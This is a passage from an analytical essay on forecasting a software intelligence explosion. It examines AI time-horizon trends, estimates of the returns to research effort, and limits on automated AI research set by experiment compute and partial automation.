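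Unlike a speed-up from a feedback loop, one from reinforcement learning should fade unless something replaces it, because developers could scale up reinforcement learning very quickly only while it used a small share of their compute. In the summer of 2025, the evidence pointed to a modest speed-up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought that scaled-up reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour horizons by August, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Greenblatt put the doubling time for horizons at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

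METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, about 110 days, would extend that series downward. The four figures are weak evidence of a super-exponential curve, even though they shrink as its doubling times would. They come from different sets of tasks and cover periods of different lengths, and the latest is an average over several models rather than the length of one new doubling. They do show that progress had not slowed to its old pace by November 2026. By then, unlike in 2024, AI tools were good enough that they could plausibly have contributed to the faster pace.

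### The curve in AI 2027

Some forecasters assumed a bend in the curve before one had appeared in the data. The best-known case is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. One version of their timeline model extended METR's time horizon along a super-exponential curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings together then take ten times as long as the first. If the first takes four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at one minute or one hour.

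Todd describes a common argument for this shape, which is that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should manage several months without learning much more. An AI that could match people on tasks of every length would also have an infinite time horizon, so the curve would have to go vertical at some point. A reader of Todd's essay objects that people do not develop this way, since a junior programmer who handles multiweek features well is still far from ready to guide a large project for years.

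In June 2025 the pseudonymous critic titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that Lifland and colleagues had given little justification for the super-exponential shape and that it fitted the historical record badly. METR's own analysis supports the second point. For models from early 2019 to March 2025, an exponential fitted the horizons much better than a hyperbola did. Lifland's group accepted several of the corrections and changed the model, but kept the super-exponential option because they thought the conceptual case for it was sound. Their new model, released at the end of 2025, put full automation of coding about three years later than the original. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, notes that the group's more recent updates again project a singularity fairly soon.

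The early data fell well short of the curve. A commenter in the discussion of GPT-5 on tdo's page pointed out that the super-exponential line reached four hours, at 80% success, by the end of 2025. GPT-5 was at 25 minutes four months before then. Todd gives about one hour for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, still two doublings below the line's end-of-2025 value. Based on its AECI score, Todd expected the next Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, to reach about six hours that spring, which would have closed most of the gap.

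Naam finds a much larger gap in records of real work. OpenAI and Google have published success rates for tasks inside their own companies, and at 80% success the horizon on the *AI 2027* curve is more than 110 times as long as either company's. Much of that gap comes from differences in the kinds of task being compared. METR's original tasks are self-contained and scored automatically, and METR finds that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible for anyone. The growth rate is the more relevant comparison, and OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the curve from June to October 2026, though four months is a short record.

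In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts METR's finding of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, whereas the time horizon lagged behind the forecast curve. Both comparisons can be right, because the forecasters modelled AI's contribution to research separately from the time horizon, whose shortening doubling times came from the assumption about skills. The lag counted against that assumption but did not test the one about AI's contribution to research.

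## Estimating the returns to research effort

Testing whether the returns to research effort, r, are above the threshold of 1 requires knowing both how fast AI improved and how much research the improvement took. Capability curves show only how fast AI improved.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

The estimate starts from two series of data: an output series for the technology level A, usually training efficiency, and an input series for research effort, usually a count of staff, authors or papers. If both have grown at steady rates for long enough, the balanced growth path of Jones's law gives

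r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of research effort

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, on whose 2025 estimates Chan and colleagues rely, collected such rates for the period after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, while the training efficiency of language models grew about threefold. Growth rates in Jones's law compound continuously, so the division uses natural logarithms:

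- research labour grew by 0.85 a year, a doubling every 9.8 months
- training efficiency grew by 1.1 a year, a doubling every 7.6 months
- r = 1.1/0.85 = 1.3

The estimate of r is only slightly above 1, and it would be just under 1 if efficiency had doubled every ten months. The calculation also leaves out experiment compute, which OpenAI increased even faster than its staff. Including it lowers the estimate.

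Dividing the rates gives r exactly only if A's growth rate is constant. Jones's law implies that this growth rate grows at a rate of λ × (growth rate of effort) − β × (growth rate of A). If progress was speeding up in those years, as the capability scores for 2024 suggest, the simple ratio understates r. With β = 0.5 and a growth rate of A that rises by 10% a year, the same data give an r of 1.5. But this correction is valid only if research labour caused the speed-up, and it makes the estimate worse if extra compute did.

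A long record with ups and downs allows a fuller estimate. Taking logarithms of Jones's law gives

log(growth rate of A) = log δ + λ log(research effort) − β log A

which ordinary regression can fit. The equation has three unknowns, so Erdil and colleagues need at least four readings of A, and more once the data contain noise. With fewer readings, they use Bayesian inference: they start from a broad range of plausible parameter values and shift weight toward those that fit the data. The answer then depends partly on the starting range.

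### Estimates from chess to language models

Computer chess has the best data. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, publish the Elo gain from each update and the number of tests they run on proposed changes. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes how Erdil and colleagues converted the Elo gains into equivalent savings in computing time and used the number of tests as the input. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the error follows a normal distribution, the chance that r is above 1 is about one in eight. Every test uses computing time, so this input mixes developers' labour with experiments.

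The table lists their results, with some central values as Forethought reports them.

| Field | Output | Input | Data | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | computing time for a given strength | tests of proposed changes | detailed series, 2013–2024 | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Computer vision | training efficiency | authors | one average growth rate, 2012–2022 | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | amount of experience needed | authors | one average growth rate | 1.6 |
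| Logic solvers | solving efficiency | authors | one average growth rate | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | solving efficiency | authors | one average growth rate, 2001–2020 | 1.1 |
| US economy | productivity | research spending divided by wages | yearly series, 1948–2014 | 0.25 (standard error 0.06 if λ is above 0) |

In the four fields with only a single average growth rate, r is not significantly above 1. We also can't use one average to test whether Jones's law fits a field. Epoch AI therefore gives the chess estimate more weight, although chess programming resembles AI research less than computer vision does.

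Ho and Whitfill applied the Bayesian method to three areas of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. Chan and colleagues give the 90% intervals as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and, for language models, 1.07 to 3.21. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

Two Forethought papers adjust the computer vision estimate for the conditions of a software intelligence explosion. In the first, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson also make a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median algorithm became 28% more efficient each year, while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which puts r near 4. They advise taking this estimate "with an especially large grain of salt". In the underlying study, nearly half of the classes of algorithm barely improved, while about a quarter doubled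 in efficiency in under a year, so r could range from about 0 to above 10 depending on the class.

For AI software, Eth and Davidson estimate returns to research effort of 1 to 4, after raising the measured values to account for new capabilities and for improvements made after pretraining. They lower this range to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power would stop growing.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, spells out the adjustments one at a time.

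| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| none | estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| × 2 | efficient training produces better researchers as well as more of them | 2.8 |
| × 1.45 | developers also improve models after pretraining | 4 |
| × 0.75 | compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| × 9/16 | no larger hardware arrives on which new kinds of algorithm would work | 1.7 |
| − 0.5 | researchers will have made many of the easier improvements by 2030 | 1.2 |

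The factor of 9/16 compares two measurements of progress in image recognition. Efficiency doubled every 9 months across all levels of performance, but only every 16 months at one fixed level. Most of the other steps are judgements. The first factor is set at 2, but the evidence for it ranges from 1.7 (small machine-learning experiments) to 2.5 (studies of human productivity). Using 1.7 would make the final figure 1.0, and using 2.5 would make it 1.5.

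Davidson and Houlden allow a factor of three in either direction, which gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r and a probability of about 60% that r is above 1. These figures express their uncertainty carefully but add no new measurement to the 1.4 they started with. Counting only efficiency gains, they get a range of 1 to 2.

### Who counts as a researcher

Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers on deep learning and language processing as their input for language models. Chan and colleagues describe the input as the number of unique authors. Either count leaves out work in neighbouring fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which carry signals past some of a network's layers and came largely from computer vision research.

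Counting only company staff leaves out university research, which has probably grown more slowly. If the whole research community behind language models grew 1.8-fold a year instead of 2.3-fold, the worked example would give an r of about 1.9. But many ideas from universities may not work at the scale of the largest models, which would justify leaving those researchers out.

Erdil and colleagues warn that the choice of whom to count as a researcher matters most in young fields. A narrow group, such as people who train frontier models, starts from a small base and can grow much faster than the broader field, so counting only that group gives a lower r than counting the whole field. A company's total staff also includes people who do no research, and rapid hiring may change the average researcher's ability.

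AI tools now make the employee count harder to interpret. Todd considered a 1.6-fold increase in each researcher's output plausible for early 2026. If that increase came evenly over three years, effective research labour grew by 1.0 a year instead of 0.85, and the r of 1.3 would fall to 1.1. The error from ignoring this grows as AI does more of the research, so anyone repeating the estimate with 2026 data will need to measure AI's contribution as well as the number of employees.

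### Two rising lines

Dividing one growth rate by another always gives a number, even if the supposed input had no effect on the output. Ideally, researchers would choose the input measure that best explains fluctuations in the output, but Erdil and colleagues found that often no available measure does significantly better than the assumption that research effort has no effect (λ = 0).

λ and β are hard to estimate separately for the US economy. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, so the ratio of the growth rates is 0.27. But the two series have a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data provide only about as much information for separating λ and β as three years of independent data. The best fit has λ at 1.33 and β at 5.42, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 2.5. Erdil and colleagues repeated the fit on 100 resampled versions of the data, and λ was negative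 in six of them, which would mean that more research slowed productivity growth. Their test could not rule out that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13).

Research surely contributes something to productivity, so it is reasonable to assume that λ is above 0. This assumption makes the estimate of r fairly precise, but the estimate then rests partly on the assumption. The AI estimates have the same weakness and much shorter records. Staff, chips, spending and model efficiency all rose steeply together between 2022 and 2025, so those years provide almost no evidence about what would happen if research labour grew a hundredfold while the number of chips stayed constant.

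### How much of the progress was algorithmic

The output series for language models comes from an equation that *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) fitted to the size, training data and prediction error of about 230 models. The equation includes two factors for how efficiently a model uses its size and its data. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that the fit assumes these factors grow exponentially with the calendar date. The fit therefore produces an average rate, a doubling about every eight months, and cannot show acceleration.

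Forethought's 95% interval for this doubling time is 5 to 14 months. If research labour doubled every 9.8 months, this uncertainty alone means r could be anywhere from 0.7 (at 14 months) to 2.0 (at 5 months).

Whitfill also identifies a source of bias. Developers choose how much compute to use partly according to how good their algorithms are, and the data do not fully record algorithm quality. The fit can therefore fail to separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of more compute. Correcting for this may cut the total measured gain of about 22,000-fold by a factor of ten. That would lower both the logarithm of the gain and r by 23%, taking r from 1.22 to 0.94 with the OpenAI staff figures.

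*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three other estimates that show a similar pace, with efficiency doubling every 8, 6 and 7.5 months, but argues that the agreement is misleading. Two of them concern the cost of training a model, and the third the cost of running one, which has fallen mostly because developers train small models to imitate large ones.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They trained small language models with and without each invention and compared the compute needed to reach the same performance. Together, the inventions they tested, including the switch from an older network design called the LSTM to the transformer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text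 into fragments, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network at a time, raises that factor to 76, but the measured gain is nearly 300 times larger.

Much of the difference appears only with more compute. At a harder performance target, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. Prediction error falls as a power of training compute, and the exponent is larger for the transformer, so its advantage keeps widening as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the training budgets of 2023 and get a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the transformer and a better division of compute between model size and training data, and the value of both changes depends on compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had attributed only about a fifth of the gains to the transformer, but noted that this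 could be too low if the transformer also made scaling easier.

Measured efficiency can therefore grow even when nobody discovers anything. Suppose developers keep training the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer with a budget that grows about fourfold a year. According to Gundlach and colleagues, its efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at about twofold relative to an ordinary transformer. With the OpenAI staff figures, the first comparison gives an r of 0.6 and the second an r of 0, even though the models are the same.

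The next table divides several published rates of progress by the same staff growth rate, 0.85 a year. The rates cover different periods, so the last column shows only how sensitive r is to the choice of output series.

| Output series | Efficiency gain per year | Doubling time | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6.3-fold | 4.5 months | 2.2 |
| Rate used by Ho and Whitfill | 3.0-fold | 7.6 months | 1.3 |
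| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 1.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, growing compute | 2.1-fold | 11 months | 0.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small compute | 1.5-fold | 21 months | 0.5 |

The fastest estimate assumes that efficiency gains are the same at every scale, because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had too little data to test this.

Growth in compute has therefore probably inflated r. On fixed hardware, the transformer's advantage over older designs would stop widening, and that part of measured progress would end. However, a new invention with the same property would deliver its full gain immediately on today's large computers, so fixed hardware doesn't justify using the small-compute figure of 0.5 for an explosion. The right figure depends largely on whether researchers can recognise such inventions in small experiments. Josephson's *How fast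 can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and test.

Gundlach and colleagues' results are also uncertain. Their largest models had about 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures depend on a long extrapolation. Their total is still a factor of 6.5 below 22,000, and the study excludes reinforcement learning and everything after 2023. The finding that gains depend on scale is more certain than the exact figure of 88%.

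They also found that gains overlap. Multiplying the separate savings from the inventions they tested predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but they measured a 7.9-fold one. Forethought's upward adjustments to r similarly multiply the gains from pretraining, later training and added capability. Those gains are less alike, so they may overlap less, but nobody has measured the difference.

Better training data complicate the estimate further. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs and datasets from different years, from GPT-2 and a 2019 collection of web pages to their 2025 counterparts, and found that most of the improvement came from the data. They call it naive to conclude that work on model design mattered much less. Gundlach and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies, put the contribution of data at no more than about threefold.

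Whether better data drove progress matters for both series. If it did, research effort should include the people who collected, filtered and wrote the data, but few counts of machine-learning authors include them. It would also affect what happens after automation, because AI systems can filter text and write practice problems with checkable answers, but adding more AI researchers cannot produce another internet's worth of human writing.

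### Beyond the observed range

An intelligence explosion would take research labour far outside the range of the data. Company staff grew 2.3-fold a year, whereas automation could multiply research labour a thousandfold within a few years. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, but Jones's law puts no limit on how many researchers can work in parallel, so it predicts that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress instantly. An r that describes ordinary hiring may therefore be too high for a sudden, much larger increase in AI researchers.

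r may also change as software improves. Davidson and Houlden assume that it falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit of what software can do. In their central case, r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 11 factors of ten away. It drops to 1 after one sixth of that distance, when training has become about 70 times as efficient, and progress slows from then on. This path for r is an assumption, and they say it could be badly wrong in either direction.

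Chan and colleagues instead hold r constant to reach their estimate of a tenfold pace within about 1.5 years of full automation, when a year of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks. This requires several conditions:

- AI systems do all the research.
- λ and β stay near 1.40 and 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, while software efficiency improves about 360-fold.
- Each doubling of efficiency doubles the effective number of researchers.
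- Software efficiency doubles in 4.5 months at the start.
- Experiment compute, training data, tasks that resist automation and long training runs do not hold progress back.

The calculation takes its starting pace and its value of r from different output series. With the 7.6-month doubling time from Ho and Whitfill's company data, the tenfold speed-up takes about 29 months instead of 17. The result also depends heavily on how far r is above 1. If r is 1.07, the bottom of the interval for language models, and β is unchanged, the speed-up takes about seven years and requires software to improve a hundred-trillion-fold. On the other hand, Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, although full automation would probably cause an immediate jump.

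### A result that would count against an explosion

An estimate of r whose whole uncertainty interval is below 1 would be strong evidence against a software intelligence explosion. To be convincing, the estimate would have to measure A by how much research labour the software can supply, count the work of AI systems as part of research effort, and remove the contribution of growing compute. It would also have to come from large, recent models, since r may differ at smaller scales.

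How far r falls below 1 also matters. With λ = 1 and r = 0.95, each doubling takes only about 4% longer than the one before. That would rule out an asymptote under Jones's law, but progress could remain very fast for years after the initial jump from automation. At r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress would soon slow visibly.

Existing intervals for r include values on both sides of 1 mainly because most rely on a single average growth rate and because research effort and efficiency have grown at similar speeds, so a moderate error in either rate can move their ratio across 1. The interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, stays above 1 only if the chosen output series is right. Using the slower growth that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed would lower r by about 30% and the bottom of the interval to about 0.75.

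More years of the same data would reduce the uncertainty only slowly. Even for chess, which has 11 years of detailed data, the standard error would have to fall from 0.15 to below 0.09 for an r of 0.83 to differ significantly from 1. If the error shrinks with the square root of the length of the record, that would take about 33 years of data.

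## Experiment compute as a limit on the loop

Even a precise estimate of r above 1 would not show that automated research can keep accelerating. Estimates based only on the number of researchers leave out experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to test their ideas. Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a week. If AI systems multiply the research staff a thousandfold, the company has far more ideas to test but still gets 100 results a week. As improvements get harder to find, each doubling of efficiency takes more experiments, so progress slows however large the staff becomes.

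Cunningham and colleagues distinguish experiment compute from the compute that runs AI researchers and the compute that trains the final model, since a shortage of any of the three could hold back progress. Many growth models still leave experiments out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, mentions that experiment compute could be a bottleneck but models only the replacement of human labour by AI labour.

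### How well labour can replace compute

Economists often describe such limits with a constant-elasticity production function:

F = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

- F is effective research effort, which replaces L in Jones's law.
- K is experiment compute.
- L is research labour, human and AI together.
- γ is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, which Nordhaus used for information and other inputs. Here it measures how easily labour can replace compute.

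At σ = 1 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, K^γ L^(1−γ). The table shows how much research effort rises when labour grows and compute stays fixed, with γ = 0.5 and both inputs starting at 1.

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | none |

When σ is below 1, compute and labour are complements, and even infinitely many researchers cannot push effort past a ceiling. With equal weights on compute and labour, the ceiling is about 5 at σ = 0.7, roughly the σ that the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated for labour and capital in US manufacturing. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) uses σ = 0.83 as an example, which gives a ceiling of about 30. Factories may be a poor guide to AI research, so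 these values mainly show how much any estimate of the ceiling depends on measuring σ accurately.

Once effort reaches its ceiling, Jones's law works as it does for a fixed staff, and the growth rate falls as A^(−β). Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for explosive growth when AI can fully replace human researchers and only software improves:

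- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. A fixed staff of humans could then produce an explosion too, and Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.
- If σ equals 1, (1−γ) × r must exceed 1.
- If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, as in the models without experiments.

### Labour's share of the returns

The condition for σ = 1 follows from putting the Cobb-Douglas function into Jones's law:

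dA/dt = δ (K^γ L^(1−γ))^λ A^(1−β)

With the loop closed, L = C·A. If K and C are constant, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^((1−γ)λ − β). Better software increases research labour but not the number of chips, so only labour's share of λ, which is (1−γ)λ, feeds back into the loop.

Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r for three areas of AI research have central values from 1.2 to 1.9. They inferred γ from spending. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute was 59% of the total. That share rises to about 75% if the calculation counts only research staff, includes their shares in the company, and uses a broader definition of research spending. Ho and Whitfill settled on two thirds for compute. If labour's share is therefore one third, r must exceed 3 for progress to accelerate, or equivalently, r multiplied by one third must exceed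 1. Their central values give products between 0.4 and 0.6, and the top of the interval for language models, 3.21, gives 1.07.

The estimate based on OpenAI's staff falls further, because compute also belongs in the measured input. OpenAI's compute spending grew by 1.3 a year in continuous terms, compared with 0.85 for staff, so the combined input grew by

⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85 = 1.15

Dividing the efficiency growth of 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of 0.96 instead of 1.3. Labour's third of that is 0.32.

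Accounting for experiments can turn an acceleration into a slowdown. With λ = 1 and r = 1.9, each doubling of efficiency takes 28% less time than the one before if experiments are ignored, but 14% more if they are included and labour's share is one third.

But spending shares equal the true weights only if companies can buy as much of each input as they want at the going price. If they cannot find enough good researchers, labour contributes more than its share of the budget suggests. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a central guess that research progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, with labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible. Under the central guess, staff who work four times as fast make research go about 2.15 times as fast. These exponents apply to increases in staff speed of less than about 30-fold. Speeding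 up staff helps more than enlarging the staff by the same factor.

With a labour exponent of 0.55, the corrected value is 0.57 for the OpenAI data and 1.05 for the language-model estimate, which was 1.9 before the correction. So even without a hard ceiling, the corrected value can fall on either side of the threshold. Davidson and Houlden reduced r by only a quarter, from 4 to 3, to account for fixed experiment compute. They then multiplied by 9/16 and subtracted 0.5, which gave 1.2. If they had reduced r by two thirds, to 1.33, the same two steps would have given 0.25.

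### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the research they want to do. The ratio of compute to staff should then follow

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

so σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the regression allows for lasting differences between companies.

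In the baseline version, K is raw research compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and companies bought far more of it per employee. The estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. This estimate implies that researchers can easily replace compute.

The alternative version replaces K with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models:

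number of frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

Here x is the gain from extrapolating. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is as informative as a full-scale one, x is 1,000. Training runs grew so fast that frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies did not shift their spending toward staff. The estimated elasticity, σ, is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, which rises to 0.42 after allowing for errors in the data. The theory does not permit a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

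The two versions give different results because they measure research compute differently. If a company increases both its research compute and its largest training run tenfold, it has ten times as much research compute in the baseline version, but in the alternative version it can run no more experiments than before. The answer therefore depends on whether experiments must grow with frontier models to be useful. Whitfill and Wu note that if the baseline version is correct, controlling for training compute should not change its estimate, but the estimate changes drastically. However, the baseline version has better data.

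They repeated both estimates with different data and methods.

| Data or method | Observations | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in labour cost | 27 | 2.77 | 0.13 |

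Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar. That is true of the frontier version, but changing the compute price calculation lowers the baseline elasticity estimate from well above 1 to 0.89 (standard error 0.10). The lower estimate is compatible with an elasticity of 1, where the Cobb-Douglas correction applies.

The frontier estimate has a more serious problem. Companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company and year. The number of frontier experiments is then constant by assumption, apart from x. The regression is supposed to measure how well two inputs substitute for each other, but the data contain no variation in one of them. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. The line between research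 and training is also unclear. Denain and Wu describe the final training run as the last step in a long process that includes experiments at various scales and models that companies never release.

Other inputs are rough too. The staff counts include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. A reader of the study calculated that its method puts OpenAI's research compute at about $30 million, although OpenAI spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024. Such an error would cancel out only if it were the same proportion every year. Whitfill and Wu also caution that their sample is small, that wages and compute use may influence each other, and that the model treats all researchers as equally able. Fast or exceptionally able AI systems doing research might replace compute in ways that hiring more people could not.

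I read the study as suggesting that the definition of a useful experiment matters more than the precise elasticity, and I wouldn't give either number much weight.

### Smaller, cheaper and better-chosen experiments

Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute limits mixed. They conclude from Whitfill and Wu's results that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. They also point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments. The best evidence for this comes from scaling laws research, in which researchers train a series of small models, fit a curve to their errors, and use it to predict the error of a much larger model.

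Scaling laws work well for a known design, but predicting which new design will perform best at large scale is harder. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses the problem that the benefits of the transformer and mixture-of-experts models appear only at large scale, which handicaps AI researchers with small experiment budgets. But small experiments can reveal a trend. Someone who trained the transformer and the LSTM at several small scales could have seen the widening gap that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

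In Whitfill and Wu's model, extrapolation must also keep improving to affect whether growth becomes explosive. If x stays constant at 1,000, researchers can run a thousand times as many experiments, but this increase happens only once, while the number of AI researchers keeps growing.

Software progress might supply the continuing improvement by making experiments cheaper. If the same chips can train a test model in half the time, they can run twice as many tests. Suppose each doubling of A makes a useful experiment 2^m times cheaper, with m between 0 and 1. Compute and labour then both become more productive as software improves. If σ is below 1, the slower-growing input sets the pace, and progress accelerates when

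m × r > 1

At m = 1, the compute needed for an experiment falls as fast as the compute needed to run an AI researcher, and the original threshold of r = 1 applies again. Each doubling of efficiency would have to cut the compute needed for a useful experiment by about 31% if r = 1.9, and by 44% if r = 1.2.

Chan et al. and Whitfill and Wu both give a reason to expect a low m. More efficient algorithms improve the test model and the frontier model equally, so the number of frontier-scale tests that the chips can run stays the same. A company could avoid this limit for a time by keeping its models at a fixed level of capability and using the saved compute for more experiments. It could then run ever more copies of an equally able researcher, but it would have to put off training a better one. Measured gains in training efficiency do not settle whether m is low, because they show that a given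 level of performance now takes less compute to reach, and researchers at the frontier may need tests at a higher level each year.

AI systems could also choose experiments better. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were, in some situations, more accurate than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. This is direct evidence of better selection, but it does not show how much compute a company would save. If one in ten tested ideas works, choosing perfectly from the same list would save at most 90% of the experiments. That would speed up progress as much as a tenfold increase in compute, but it could happen only once. A lasting effect would require AI researchers to keep finding ideas that bring larger gains per experiment, or improvements they can establish by reasoning alone.

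### The signature of a compute limit

If σ is well below 1 and experiments do not get cheaper, progress eventually follows compute, however fast research labour grows. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, raising labour from 100 to 1,000 times its starting level increases research effort by less than 1%. Doubling compute at that point nearly doubles it. On a balanced path,

growth rate of A = r × growth rate of experiment compute

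For example, with r = 1 and experiment compute doubling every year, software efficiency would eventually double every year too, even if the number of AI researchers grew a hundredfold annually. If the company then stopped adding chips, efficiency growth would start to slow. If efficiency growth instead kept accelerating through several doublings of efficiency while experiment compute stayed fixed, that would be strong evidence against such a limit.

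An initial speed-up is weak evidence about whether compute will limit the loop, because automation can raise research effort considerably before it reaches a ceiling. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, the ceiling is twice the starting pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

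The limit is also hard to see while companies keep adding chips. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These figures include more than experiments, but they show that hardware is not yet fixed. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Labour and compute then rise together, and it is impossible to tell from the record which caused the progress.

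Comparing companies could separate the two. Suppose one laboratory has ten times as much experiment compute as another, with the same staff and AI tools. The next table shows how many times faster the first laboratory's research goes than the second's, before and after AI multiplies labour in both a thousandfold, again with γ = 0.5.

| σ | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 9.9-fold |
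| 1 | 3.2-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 2 | 4.3-fold | 1.1-fold |

A laboratory with more compute is ahead in every case, so its lead alone is not evidence of a hard limit. The change in that lead as AI labour becomes abundant is evidence, because the gap in research pace widens if compute and labour are complements and closes if they are substitutes.

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The companies also differ in their AI tools, and a company with little compute can learn from published methods or train its models on the outputs of stronger ones, so a narrow gap between their released models would not rule out a compute limit. A fair comparison would count the original improvements each laboratory finds and credit copied ones to whoever paid for the experiments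 behind them.

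## When only part of the research is automated

A shortage of experiments can hold back AI research even if AI systems do all the researchers' work. If they do only part of it, the tasks that still need people can also hold the research back. Suppose a project takes a person 100 hours and AI takes over 90 of them. Even if the AI finishes its share instantly, the person still needs ten hours per project, so output can rise at most tenfold. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert.

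Aghion, Jones and Jones turn this idea into a growth model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Research consists of many tasks, and machines do some while people do the rest. The elasticity of substitution, σ, now measures how well extra output on one task makes up for too little on another. The paper focuses on values below 1, where every task is essential. Above 1, research could do without people, and accumulating machines would produce explosive growth even if AI took over no further tasks.

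The table shows the most that research output can rise when 90% of tasks become free.

| σ | People stay on their old tasks | People move to the remaining 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | 10-fold |
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
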